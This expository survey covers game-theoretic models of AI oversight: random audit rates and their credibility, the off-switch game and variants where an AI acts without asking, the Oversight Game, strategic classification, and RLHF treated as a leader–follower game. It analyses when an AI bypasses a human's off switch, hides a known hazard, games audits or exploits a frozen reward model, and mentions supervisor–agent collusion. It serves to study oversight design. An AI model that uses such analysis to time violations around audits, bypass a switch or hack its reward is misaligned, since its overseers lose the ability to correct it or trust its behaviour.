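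In a security game, a defender spreads limited resources over targets instead of periods. The defender commits to a probability of protecting each target, and an attacker observes these probabilities and picks a target. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists patrol schedules for the US Federal Air Marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport among the applications.

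Kim and colleagues propose using leader–follower games for AI oversight in three areas: checking human feedback for tampering, assigning reviewers to evaluate models, and choosing which models to deploy on which tasks. In each case the overseer commits to a randomised policy, which the adversary observes. The adversary is usually a person, such as an annotator who submits corrupted data, or a stand-in for the worst possible failure. Kim and colleagues explicitly avoid treating the AI model as the strategic agent. Their paper is a research agenda with no new theorem or experiment, and they note that the payoffs would be hard to estimate in practice.

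A randomised policy could help a reviewer who can watch either medical or coding tasks, but not both. Suppose an attacker gains 3 from an unwatched failure in medicine, 1 from an unwatched failure in coding and nothing from a watched one. If the reviewer always watches medicine, the attacker targets coding and gains 1. If the reviewer watches medicine three quarters of the time and coding the rest, the attacker's expected gain is only 3/4 from either target.

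### Will the overseer keep to its rate?

The inspector in the illustration would like to announce a 20% rate and then inspect nothing, but if the agent suspects this, it will violate. Von Stengel suggests deciding when to inspect with a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probability the other side can verify. An overseer of software could similarly fix the sampling rate in code before the agent starts work, though the agent would still need reason to believe that the code is in use.

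*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) compares inspection with and without such a commitment. A user pays an AI provider for work but cannot see which model the provider uses, so the provider may substitute a cheaper one. The user first sees a rough signal of quality, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a closer inspection.

In one example from Saig and colleagues, a good model costs the provider 1 and produces work worth 2 to the user, while a bad model costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The initial signal is uninformative, and an inspection costs the user 1. If the user always inspects, it spends 1 on the inspection and 1 on the provider, and has nothing left. If it instead commits to inspecting 10% of the time and paying 10 if it finds good work, and nothing otherwise, it still pays the provider an average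 of 1 but spends only 0.1 on inspection, so it keeps 0.9. A 1% rate with a payment of 100 leaves it 0.99. An even lower rate is always better, but a rate of zero gives the provider no incentive. Saig and colleagues prove that, for this reason, there is often no best commitment. They consider such contracts impractical because the payments become extremely large.

Saig and colleagues then suppose that the user can commit to payments but not to inspection probabilities, which would be hard to enforce in some settings. The provider will believe that inspections are random only if the user is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so the user must expect to save enough on the payment to cover the cost of inspecting. In the example above, this requirement eliminates the entire gain from randomising, and the user is back to 0. They prove that, in general, a best contract exists without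 commitment to inspection probabilities, and that random inspection still helps in some cases.

The experiments used existing benchmark data to calculate what contracts would achieve, with no real provider responding to them. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, the best contract inspected every short answer and gave the user 14% more utility than the best contract without this second stage. This result supports selective inspection, but the experiments did not test whether the user could commit to a random inspection rate.

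Agarwal and colleagues instead have a principal keep adjusting the rewards of both the solver and the auditor. They trained two language models based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote code or abstained. The auditor saw the code, but not whether it was correct, and could write a test meant to expose a bug. For each round of training, an automatic controller chose one of eight reward tables, based on how well earlier choices had served the principal's goals.

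The share of the solver's responses that contained incorrect code fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% when the reward table was fixed, and at 62% when the solver trained without an auditor. On 400 new tasks, the share was 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained with fixed, simple rewards. But the solver also abstained much more often and solved fewer of these tasks than that model. Each method had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The principal commits to a reward table within each round, but nobody commits to an audit rate. Agarwal and colleagues also discuss handing the monitoring to a supervisor with its own rewards, which can restore commitment but risks collusion between the supervisor and the agent it monitors.

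An inspector that keeps its word may still lose its credibility. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, studies a firm that is unsure whether its inspector has the capacity to audit. In each period the two act simultaneously, then both see whether an audit took place. Each missed audit makes the firm doubt the inspector's capacity more. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough run of missed audits leads the firm to violate even when the inspector is capable and trying as hard as it can.

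The audit game gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. Suppose a capable inspector audits 30% of the time and an incapable one 5%. The agent initially thinks the inspector is capable with probability 90%, and looks only one period ahead. It expects an audit rate of 27.5%, above the 20% needed for compliance. After six periods without an audit, the rate it expects falls just below 20% and it violates. A capable inspector would produce such a run by chance 12% of the time. A single audit then raises the expected rate back to about 27%. An overseer may therefore gain from spacing its audits more evenly than chance would, as long as the agent cannot predict them.

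### Does the agent know the rate?

Kim and colleagues assume that an adversary knows the overseer's exact policy. They accept that this will rarely be true but defend the assumption as conservative, because a policy that works against a well-informed adversary should also work against a less informed one. This holds in the example with one reviewer and two kinds of task, where an attacker that doesn't know the probabilities still gets 3/4 from either target. It doesn't hold in the audit game, because an overseer that relies on deterrence needs the agent to know the audit rate. The inspector gets −0.2 if the agent sees the rate and −1.43 in simultaneous play.

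Whether the agent is deterred depends on the audit rate it believes the inspector uses. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives the condition for deterrence as pΔ ≥ D, where p is the audit rate, Δ is what the agent loses if an audit catches it and D is its gain from misbehaving. If the agent cannot observe the rate, its belief p̂ replaces p and may be lower. In the audit game, Δ is 5 and D is 1. An agent that believes the rate is only half of what the inspector announces will comply only if the announced and actual rate is at least 40%. At 40%, the inspector's loss doubles to 0.4, still much better than in simultaneous play.

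A language model may also read an audit policy without working out what it implies. In an experiment in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models read a description of an audit policy and chose from a menu of reports, only one of which was truthful. Under one policy, the chance of an audit did not depend on the report, and the truthful report had the highest expected payoff. Models overwhelmingly chose it when the menu showed each report's expected payoff, but did so much less often when they had only the description of the policy.

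The diagram for an announced rate assumes that the agent sees the rate and responds to it as well as it can. These models did not always respond that well, even when they saw the rate. An overseer that wants the benefit of commitment may therefore need to state the expected consequences of each action along with the audit rate, or let the agent learn those consequences during training.

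## The off-switch game and its variants with partial information

Unlike the inspector and the AI agent in the audit game, the human and the AI in the off-switch game want the same outcome, which is whatever is best for the human. Only the human knows what the AI's possible action is worth, and the AI must decide whether to leave the choice to the human. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the AI can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the off switch.

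Drawn as a causal game, this has a chance node V for the value of the action, a decision R for the AI and a decision H for the human. The arrows into the decisions are

V → H ← R

and all three nodes have arrows into both sides' utility nodes, which always take the same value. The human therefore knows the value of the action and sees that the AI has waited, while the AI doesn't know the value.

Suppose the action is worth +2 or −3 to the human with equal probability. Acting yields 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the AI waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting yields 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

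Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage of waiting over the next-best option is

Δ = min{ E[V | V > 0] Pr(V > 0), E[−V | V < 0] Pr(V < 0) }

The first term is the gain over switching off, and the second is the gain over acting. In the example they are 1 and 1.5, so Δ is 1.

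This result depends on the arrow from V to H. Replacing the human's judgement with a coin toss removes the arrow, and waiting then yields half of −0.5, or −0.25, on average. An AI that learns of the change before it acts switches itself off, while one that doesn't still waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such a case as turning the human into a chance node, but the type of node doesn't matter. A machine that pressed the switch exactly when V was negative would give the AI the same reason to wait as the human did.

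The arrow from R to H matters less. The human's choice has an effect only if the AI waits, so a human who knows V could choose in advance without loss. The arrow does help exclude a bad equilibrium, in which the human would stop every proposal and the AI therefore switches itself off. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because the threat to stop a good action is not credible.

### Human error and the AI's confidence

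Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. In the example, waiting then yields (1 − e) − 1.5e = 1 − 2.5e, so the AI waits if the human errs less than 40% of the time and otherwise switches itself off. A more confident AI tolerates fewer errors. If it believes the action has a 90% chance of being worth +2, acting yields 1.5 and waiting yields 1.8 − 2.1e, so it waits only if the human errs less than one time in seven and otherwise acts without permission.

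An AI that is certain of V never gains by waiting, and it is indifferent only if it expects the human to make the right choice every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not.

They also analyse a human who errs more often when less is at stake. If the AI's belief about V is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

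Δ = σ² E[π′(V)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(V) is the probability that the human allows an action worth V, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss to the extent that the human is more likely to allow better actions.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human's choice is the AI's only source of information in this model. With another source, the AI might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

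### When each side sees something the other doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. A state S determines what the action is worth, and each side receives its own observation of S:

S → O_AI → R → H ← O_H ← S

Payoffs are still shared, and the human is still rational. In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code yields these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

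| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human cannot tell which code it is proposing. The human stops the code on version 1.0, because it is worth −1 on average there, and allows it on version 2.0, because it is worth 2 on average there. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

With legacy code, this means the human chooses wrongly on both versions, stopping the one worth 3 and allowing the one that loses 1. An AI that sees legacy code therefore expects −0.5 from waiting and 1 from running it at once. With modern code, the human chooses correctly on both versions. Under the best pair of policies, the AI waits with modern code but runs legacy code without asking, even though the human is rational and the two have identical interests. This raises the average payoff to 7/4.

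Garber and colleagues interpret waiting as an implicit message, because a human who knows the AI's policy can infer from the wait that the code is modern. In this example, however, the human's best rule is to stop on version 1.0 and allow on version 2.0, with or without that inference.

The conflict disappears if one side's observation adds no information about S to the other's. If the AI's observation adds nothing, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits. If the human's adds nothing, there is one in which the AI never waits. Both results hold even if neither side knows the whole state. The original game is an example of the first case, since the human knows V and the AI has no private information. A diagram can show that the first case applies if every path from S to the AI's observation passes through the human's.

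### Higher payoffs and less deference

Garber and colleagues prove that when the two sides share payoffs and play optimally, better information never lowers the payoff. They count one pair of observations as better than another if adding noise to each side's observation separately can turn the first pair into the second. The noise on both sides may depend on a common random draw. Extra messages between the sides cannot lower the payoff either, since the sides can ignore them.

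The effect on how often the AI waits is less predictable. In one variant of the file game, the versions are 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and the payoffs are as follows:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the AI always waits for the human's decision, and the human allows the code only on version 2.0. If the human sees the whole number, they can also allow code B on version 1.1, for a gain of 3. But they would also wrongly allow code A on version 1.1 and wrongly stop it on version 1.0, so the AI runs code A without asking and waits only when it has code B.

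In another example, a programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert, and an AI sees whether their code has few, some or many bugs. In those three cases, attempting repairs is worth 2, 3 and 4 respectively to a novice, and −4, −1 and 2 to an expert. An AI that can tell the three cases apart waits unless there are many bugs. If it cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it attempts repairs in both cases and waits only when there are few.

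A third example lets the human send the AI one of two messages before either side acts. Removing the messages makes the AI wait less often.

| Change | Average payoff | How often the AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| Human sees the whole version number, not just the first digit | 1 → 4/3 | 100% → 50% |
| AI can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many" | 11/6 → 5/3 | 67% → 33% |
| Human can no longer send a message | 1.3 → 1 | 40% → 20% |

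All three changes make the AI wait less often, but the first raises the payoff and the other two lower it. Garber and colleagues explain that extra information makes new combinations of outcomes possible, and the best of these may involve more waiting or less.

Letting the AI send messages can also reduce waiting. In Garber and colleagues' example, the AI has three possible observations and always waits if it cannot communicate. With two messages available, it can use them to distinguish two of the observations and act alone after the third. With three messages, it can report everything and always wait again. (With the payoffs they give, an AI with two messages would do just as well by always waiting and using one message for two observations. Making two of the losses slightly smaller removes this tie, so the general result stands.)

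If either side can report its whole observation, the other can make the decision without any loss. In the original file game, both arrangements yield the maximum payoff of 2. The AI always waits if it reports and never waits if the human reports, so complete deference and no deference can produce the same payoff.

Finding the optimal pair of policies is NP-hard, and people may not reason about what the AI's waiting implies. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a human who decides from their own observation alone. Giving this human more information can lower the payoff, from 1/2 to 1/3 in one example, so an AI might prefer to keep the human less informed.

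Garber and colleagues argue that deference is still a concern when an AI that bypasses the human achieves a higher payoff for both, because the payoff in the model may not include everything the human cares about. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the problem to many steps. At each step, an existing AI system that the designers cannot modify proposes an action. A control layer chooses "play", to carry it out, or "ask", to defer. At the same moment, the human chooses "trust" or "oversee". The proposed action goes ahead unless the control layer asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can correct the action or shut the system down. The control layer and the human both see the current state, but no arrow joins their decisions within a step. The off-switch game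 is the special case with one step, a human who always oversees, and no correction except shutdown.

The main theorem assumes that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that a single function Φ tracks both sides' incentives: whenever one side changes its policy, its own expected payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each side's payoff can then be written as

V_AI = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_AI(π_H)

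V_H = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_H(π_AI)

where each U depends only on the other side's policy. The audit game fails this condition, because its players can take turns switching to a better action and end up where they started, and Φ cannot rise at every step of a loop.

Overman and Bayati add an "ask-burden" assumption, that U_H does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. They prove that if switching in a single state benefits the AI, it cannot harm the human. The switch leaves U_AI unchanged, so the AI's gain must come from Φ. The human gains the same amount through Φ and loses nothing through U_H.

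The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward, which makes the theorem trivial. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small amounts for asking and overseeing. They prove that, among pairs of policies that are never unsafe, the pair that loses the least reward to asking and overseeing is stable, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its policy in a way that keeps the system safe. If each correction reduces performance on the original task by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay.

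These results do not rule out unsafe equilibria. Suppose the proposed action is unsafe, with a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing lower the reward by 0.1 each. The shared payoffs for that step are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **AI asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Play with trust is an equilibrium because the AI gains nothing by asking when the human trusts, and the human gains nothing by overseeing when the AI plays. Asking with oversight is also an equilibrium. Two learners are unlikely to get stuck in the first equilibrium, which is the bad one, because asking is better for the AI as soon as the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time.

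Overman and Bayati used these numbers in a simulated grid world where an AI had learned an efficient route before lava appeared on it. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the AI by choosing a safe move at random. The AI and the simulated human learned separately. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

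The larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark for AI assistants that use software tools. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the AI and one as the human, and tested them on 30 scenarios they had not trained on.

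| | AI asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

These are averages over ten training runs. Both models had instructions to intervene in risky or ambiguous situations, and they already did so at about 85% of risky steps before training. Training changed the intervention rate more at safe steps, where it started at 40% to 50%. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate on this task, but it doesn't test how a person would respond to the requests.

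### When the human ignores a warning

Both sides of the Oversight Game know the same facts. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each side private information. Only the human knows how much they value each outcome, and only the AI knows whether its proposal is sound.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but its operator cannot tell. The retrieval is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, which happens 30% of the time. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and overseeing carries none. The robot assigns a 50% probability to the operator having these preferences. Otherwise, the operator would want the retrieval to go ahead even if the shelf is damaged.

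Before hearing from the robot, the operator values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. An operator who draws no conclusion from being asked will therefore trust the robot. The robot foresees this and doesn't ask, so it goes ahead even when it knows the shelf will collapse.

If the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, and the operator understands this, a request is enough to make the operator stop the retrieval. This policy gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round over never asking. The robot should ask about a damaged shelf whenever the chance that the operator would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12%, however rare damaged shelves are. An operator who ignores the meaning of the request will oversee only if the chance of damage is above 430/1270, or about 34%.

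A missing arrow does not explain the failure. In Tong's model the two sides choose simultaneously, but the operator's choice matters only if the robot asks, so an operator who understands this can decide in advance to oversee any request. Yet it is still an equilibrium for the robot never to ask and the operator always to trust, as in the Oversight Game.

Repeated rounds can correct the operator's belief. If the robot keeps acting, the operator sees the results and eventually learns that its proposals are harmful. In the example, each retrieval from a damaged shelf has a 90% chance of causing an accident that never happens with a sound shelf. The robot can instead ask, even though the operator will trust it this time, so that the operator knows about the damage in the next round. Tong shows that always asking when there is a hazard beats never asking if the probability that the operator would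 want to stop is above 0.12/γ, where γ is the discount factor. There is no delay if the operator responds to the request in the same round. Tong does not determine the best policy for repeated play.

### Letting the AI see the human's choice first

Suppose we reverse the arrow between the decisions in the original file game, so that the human chooses "on" or "off" first and the AI sees the choice before deciding whether to act, wait or shut down. As before, the human's choice takes effect only if the AI waits.

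A human who chooses "off" on version 1.0 and "on" on version 2.0 now reveals the version. The AI therefore knows the whole state and can run the code exactly when it is worth running, which raises the average payoff from 7/4 to 2. But with legacy code on version 1.0, the AI runs the code although the human has chosen "off", because it treats the choice as information about the version and not as a binding command. If the AI had to obey "off", but could still shut itself down after "on", the best average payoff would be 5/4.

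In Tong's example, the operator could tell the robot, before it decides, whether they would want to stop a dangerous retrieval. The robot would then ask only when the shelf was damaged and it knew the operator would act on the request. The gain over never asking would rise from 96 to 0.3 × 0.5 × (840 − 100) = 111, and the robot would ask in 15% of rounds instead of 30%.

| Model | Payoff in the original order | Payoff if the AI sees the human's choice |
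|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | 1 | 1 |
| File game | 7/4 | 2 |
| Warehouse, gain over never asking | 96 | 111 |
| Oversight Game, one unsafe step | −0.2 or −50 | −0.2 |

In the off-switch game, letting the AI see the human's choice doesn't change the payoff, because the AI has no private information to combine with that choice and so acts on it. In the Oversight Game, adding an arrow that lets the AI see the human's choice removes the bad equilibrium. The AI will ask if it sees the human overseeing, so in subgame-perfect play the human oversees. Letting the human see the AI's choice instead would work equally well, because both players agree on which outcome is best.

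### How much depends on shared payoffs

Suppose the AI in the first example gets a private bonus k whenever the action goes ahead. Acting then yields it k − 0.5 and waiting yields 1 + k/2, so it still waits if k is below 3. Above 3, it bypasses the switch because it prefers the action even when the human would lose from it. Small disagreements are therefore harmless here, since the AI defers to a rational human as long as it would not, on average, gain from the actions the human would stop.

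The warehouse robot's goals can also differ somewhat from the operator's before it stops asking about damaged shelves. If it receives a bonus of k for each retrieval, it still asks when 0.5 × (840 − k) is more than 100, so k must be below 640. Above that, it stays silent, and the operator may take its silence as a sign that the shelf is sound.

Garber and colleagues' result that more information cannot hurt depends more heavily on shared payoffs. When payoffs differ, more information can hurt even rational players, as in the versions of the T/B game where agent 2 loses by seeing agent 1's move. But Garber and colleagues' examples of an AI that avoids the switch show that shared payoffs alone do not guarantee deference.

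Overman and Bayati extend their guarantee to payoffs that differ slightly. If each side's reward at every step is within κ of a common reward, a switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI can lower the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). In a version of the grid world where the two sides have different costs, κ is 0.5. With the discount factor of 0.99 used to train the original route, the bound is 200, four times the penalty for entering the lava. That bound is too loose to explain why the simulated players still learned to avoid every violation.

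Overman and Bayati also describe a case without shared rewards, in which the human can correct the system only by shutting it down. The ask-burden assumption then holds if the human values the proposed action at least as much as the AI does. This condition excludes cases where the AI values the action more than the human does, which are the cases where an off switch is most needed.

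## A classifier and the people it judges: which side leads when both adapt

A bank that lends based on credit scores gives applicants a reason to raise their scores, for example by signing up for many credit cards. Research on strategic classification treats such cases as games between an institution that judges people with a statistical model and the people themselves, who can change their features (the measurements the model uses). In the usual account, the institution leads. It picks and publishes the decision rule that will work best after people have changed their features in response.

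Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, point out that this account assumes people react instantly. On many online platforms the institution reacts faster. They cite ride-hailing drivers who moved first by logging off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

### The slower side leads

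An email provider that keeps the same spam filter for months is the leader. Spammers have time to find messages that get through, so the provider should choose the filter with their reply in mind. If the provider instead retrains the filter every few hours while spammers revise their messages once a week, the provider becomes the follower because it updates faster. A spammer's results for the week then depend on the retrained filter, so spammers should choose messages with the retraining in mind.

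In the model of Zrnic and colleagues, the slower side updates once at the start of each epoch and the faster side then updates τ times. Let θ be the institution's model and μ the people's overall change in features. The institution's loss is L(μ, θ), and the people's loss is R(μ, θ).

If the institution is slower, it can try small random changes to θ and move in the directions that lower its loss. Zrnic and colleagues prove that its total excess loss over T epochs, compared with leading optimally, then grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average excess shrinks towards zero. The proof requires the loss L to be bounded and, after the people's best reply, to be a convex function of θ. It also requires the people to be no-regret learners, meaning that over a long epoch they do as well on average as with the best single choice of μ.

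If the institution adapts faster than the people, both sides' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which the people lead. This result requires the institution's retraining to converge to its best reply within each epoch. The people must also learn which changes serve them best after the retraining, and their updates must depend continuously on past play.

Both results hold in the limit as τ grows. In the first case, a fixed epoch length is enough if the people improve by gradient descent on a suitably curved loss and start each epoch where they left off. The results also assume that only the institution can choose its speed. Zrnic and colleagues note that if both sides could choose and both wanted to lead, each might slow down until they stopped interacting. This would be a timing game like the one between two firms that can each move early or wait.

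### When both sides prefer the people to lead

Zrnic and colleagues' first example is a linear regression. In a version with one feature, a person's true feature x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals x plus noise of variance σ². Everyone can shift their feature by up to B. The institution sees x + μ and predicts θ(x + μ), while the people want high predictions, so their average gain is μθ. The institution's loss is half the average squared error:

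L(μ, θ) = ½[(1 − θ)² + (μθ)² + σ²]

If the institution leads with any positive θ, people shift by the full B, so it does best with θ = 1/(1 + B²). If the people lead, the institution replies with θ = 1/(1 + μ²), and the people gain μ/(1 + μ²). Their gain is highest at μ = 1, because above 1 the institution relies so much less on the feature that a larger shift lowers the prediction. With B = 2 and no noise, the results are as follows.

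| | Shift μ | Weight θ | Institution's loss | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For several features with true weights β, Zrnic and colleagues give the institution's equilibrium loss as

σ²/2 + ‖β‖²b² / (2(1 + b²))

and the people's gain as ‖β‖b/(1 + b²). Here b is B if the institution leads, and the smaller of 1 and B if the people lead. The two orders therefore differ only when B is above 1.

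The institution gains nothing by leading in this example. In simultaneous play, people still shift by 2 and the institution still sets θ to 0.2, because no positive θ would make them shift less. People gain 0.1 by leading.

The advantage depends on the simplifying assumption that the regression has no constant term. If it had one, the institution could subtract the shift that everyone makes, set θ to 1 and lose nothing, whichever side moved first.

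In the second example, the institution uses logistic regression to predict a yes-or-no label, and only people with a negative label shift their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the people lead. In their simulations with B = 2, both sides did strictly better with the people leading when 10% or 50% of people had positive labels, but the order made no difference when 90% did. With B = 1, the order made no difference in any of the simulations.

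The model treats the people as one player. A single applicant has almost no effect on the retrained classifier, so each has a reason to shift by the full amount even if all would gain from shifting less. The drivers needed to coordinate to lead, and other groups may not manage it. In the model in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification (2025)*, the faster institutions re-adapt to their users, the more likely they are to end up in their least preferred outcome, which is a reason for caution about fast retraining.

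### Why following can be better

As in matching pennies, following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game. For the institution, this means that

max over μ of min over θ of L(μ, θ) ≤ min over θ of max over μ of L(μ, θ)

The left side is the institution's loss when it follows, and the right side is its loss when it leads. The inequality holds because a follower can always ignore what it sees. The inequality is strict if no pair of choices is an equilibrium of simultaneous play.

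The right side assumes that people reply to each θ in the way that hurts the institution most. In other games the follower's best reply may help the leader, as when firms set quantities and the follower cuts its output.

In the regression examples, both sides can gain from the same change of order, so the games are not zero-sum. But for any fixed θ, the shift that people like best is also the one that maximizes the institution's loss. An institution that leads therefore faces the worst case, as in a zero-sum game, and does at least as well by following.

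This reasoning no longer applies if shifting takes effort. Suppose there is no limit on μ in the one-feature regression, but a shift of μ lowers the people's payoff by μ²/2. Their best reply is then μ = θ, so a lower θ makes them shift less.

| | Shift μ | Weight θ | Institution's loss | People's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.159 | 0.233 |
| Institution leads | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.145 | 0.174 |
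| People lead | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.097 | 0.275 |

The institution now gains a little by leading and more by following. In simulations of logistic regression with a penalty on effort, Zrnic and colleagues also found that the institution did better by following, although the difference disappeared when the penalty was large and most people had positive labels.

### Both orders as diagrams

For a single applicant, let S be the true features and label, A the features the applicant chooses to show, and C the institution's decision. The diagram contains

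S → A → C

whichever side leads, because the institution always sees an applicant's features before it judges them. The difference lies in the arrows between the rule nodes:

- Institution leads: Π_C → Π_A
- People lead: Π_A → Π_C
- Simultaneous play: Π_A ⇄ Π_C

When the institution leads, it sets its policy Π_C and people adapt to it. When people lead, they set Π_A, their policy for changing their features, and the institution fits its model to the resulting data. The institution needs to know Π_A even though it sees A, because a credit score of 700 is weaker evidence of reliability if applicants have learned how to inflate their scores.

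These graphs don't show how fast each side updates. A single arrow between the rule nodes represents the limit in which the faster side has fully adapted before the slower side moves again. The modeller needs separate nodes for successive versions of the classifier and of people's behaviour to represent intermediate speeds.

### A frozen reward model as a commitment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, has a similar structure. Developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty β for moving away from its original behaviour. The reward model corresponds to the classifier, and the language model to the people it judges.

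Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats the designer who chooses the reward model and the penalty as the leader. Frozen weights make the commitment credible, because the reward model cannot change while the language model trains against it. The designer's problem is one of bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains the solution of another:

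maximise u₁(ψ, φ*(ψ)) over ψ, where φ*(ψ) maximises u₂(ψ, φ) over φ

Let ψ be the leader's parameters and φ the follower's. In a training program, an outer loop changes ψ, and an inner loop trains the follower to convergence after each change. In this account, reward hacking, where a model earns high scores for poor answers, is the follower's best reply to a badly specified commitment.

The designer may do best by committing to a reward model that differs from the user's true preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, describe a language model that gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2. If the reward model uses those values and β is 1, training raises the share of neutral answers to 23%, and the user's average utility is 1.23. Rewards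 of 0 and 3 raise the share to 69% and the utility to 1.69.

When rewards are capped, the best reward model gives the maximum reward to every answer the user values above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average utility the user ends up with. Without a cap, rewards would push the language model far from its original behaviour and make reward hacking more likely.

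Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of this scheme on two language models with about 8 billion parameters, steering their answers without retraining them. Average reward was 0.10 to 0.32 higher than with the same steering methods and unshaped rewards. GPT-4 rated the new answers at least as good in about 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so equally good methods would also score above 50%.

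A frozen reward model keeps its mistakes. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, 2026) look for these mistakes by having two language models play a zero-sum game. The leader writes an answer, and the follower sees it and writes an alternative meant to make several reward models disagree about which is better. On new prompts, the trained pair found more comparisons on which the reward models disagreed strongly and, on average, got the preference wrong. People could then label those comparisons.

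Commitment can also be built into the training procedure. In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) evaluate each candidate policy for the leader by letting followers learn to respond to it. The leader's policy must not depend on whether the followers are still learning, since otherwise the leader could show them one policy and then play another. They also prove that a learning rule that ignores the leader's effect on the followers can make the leader worse off. In a video game where two agents trade ammunition, making either the seller or the buyer the leader shifted prices and payoffs in that agent's favour.

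### When the reward model keeps learning

Developers often retrain the reward model on the language model's latest answers. If it nearly converges between updates of the language model, the order reverses and the language model leads. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show what standard training leaves out in this case. The leader's full gradient is

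du₁/dψ = ∂u₁/∂ψ + (dφ*/dψ)ᵀ ∂u₁/∂φ

where ψ now belongs to the language model and φ to the reward model. Standard training uses only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term accounts for how today's answers will change tomorrow's scores. Without it, the language model may exploit answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error.

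Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of the missing term, which lowers the score of answers that the reward model seems to overrate. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another model in place of human judges, and compared the results on 817 questions. Excluding ties, a version that consulted the judge model when computing the correction beat standard training in 63% of comparisons, and a version that estimated the correction from successive reward models did so in 55%. The 55% figure is the better guide to practice, because the first version had extra information about the true preferences.

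Foresight does not guarantee good behaviour, because the language model's objective is still its score, and the second term can also reward answers that train the reward model to overrate them. The derivation also assumes that the reward model has a unique best fit, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

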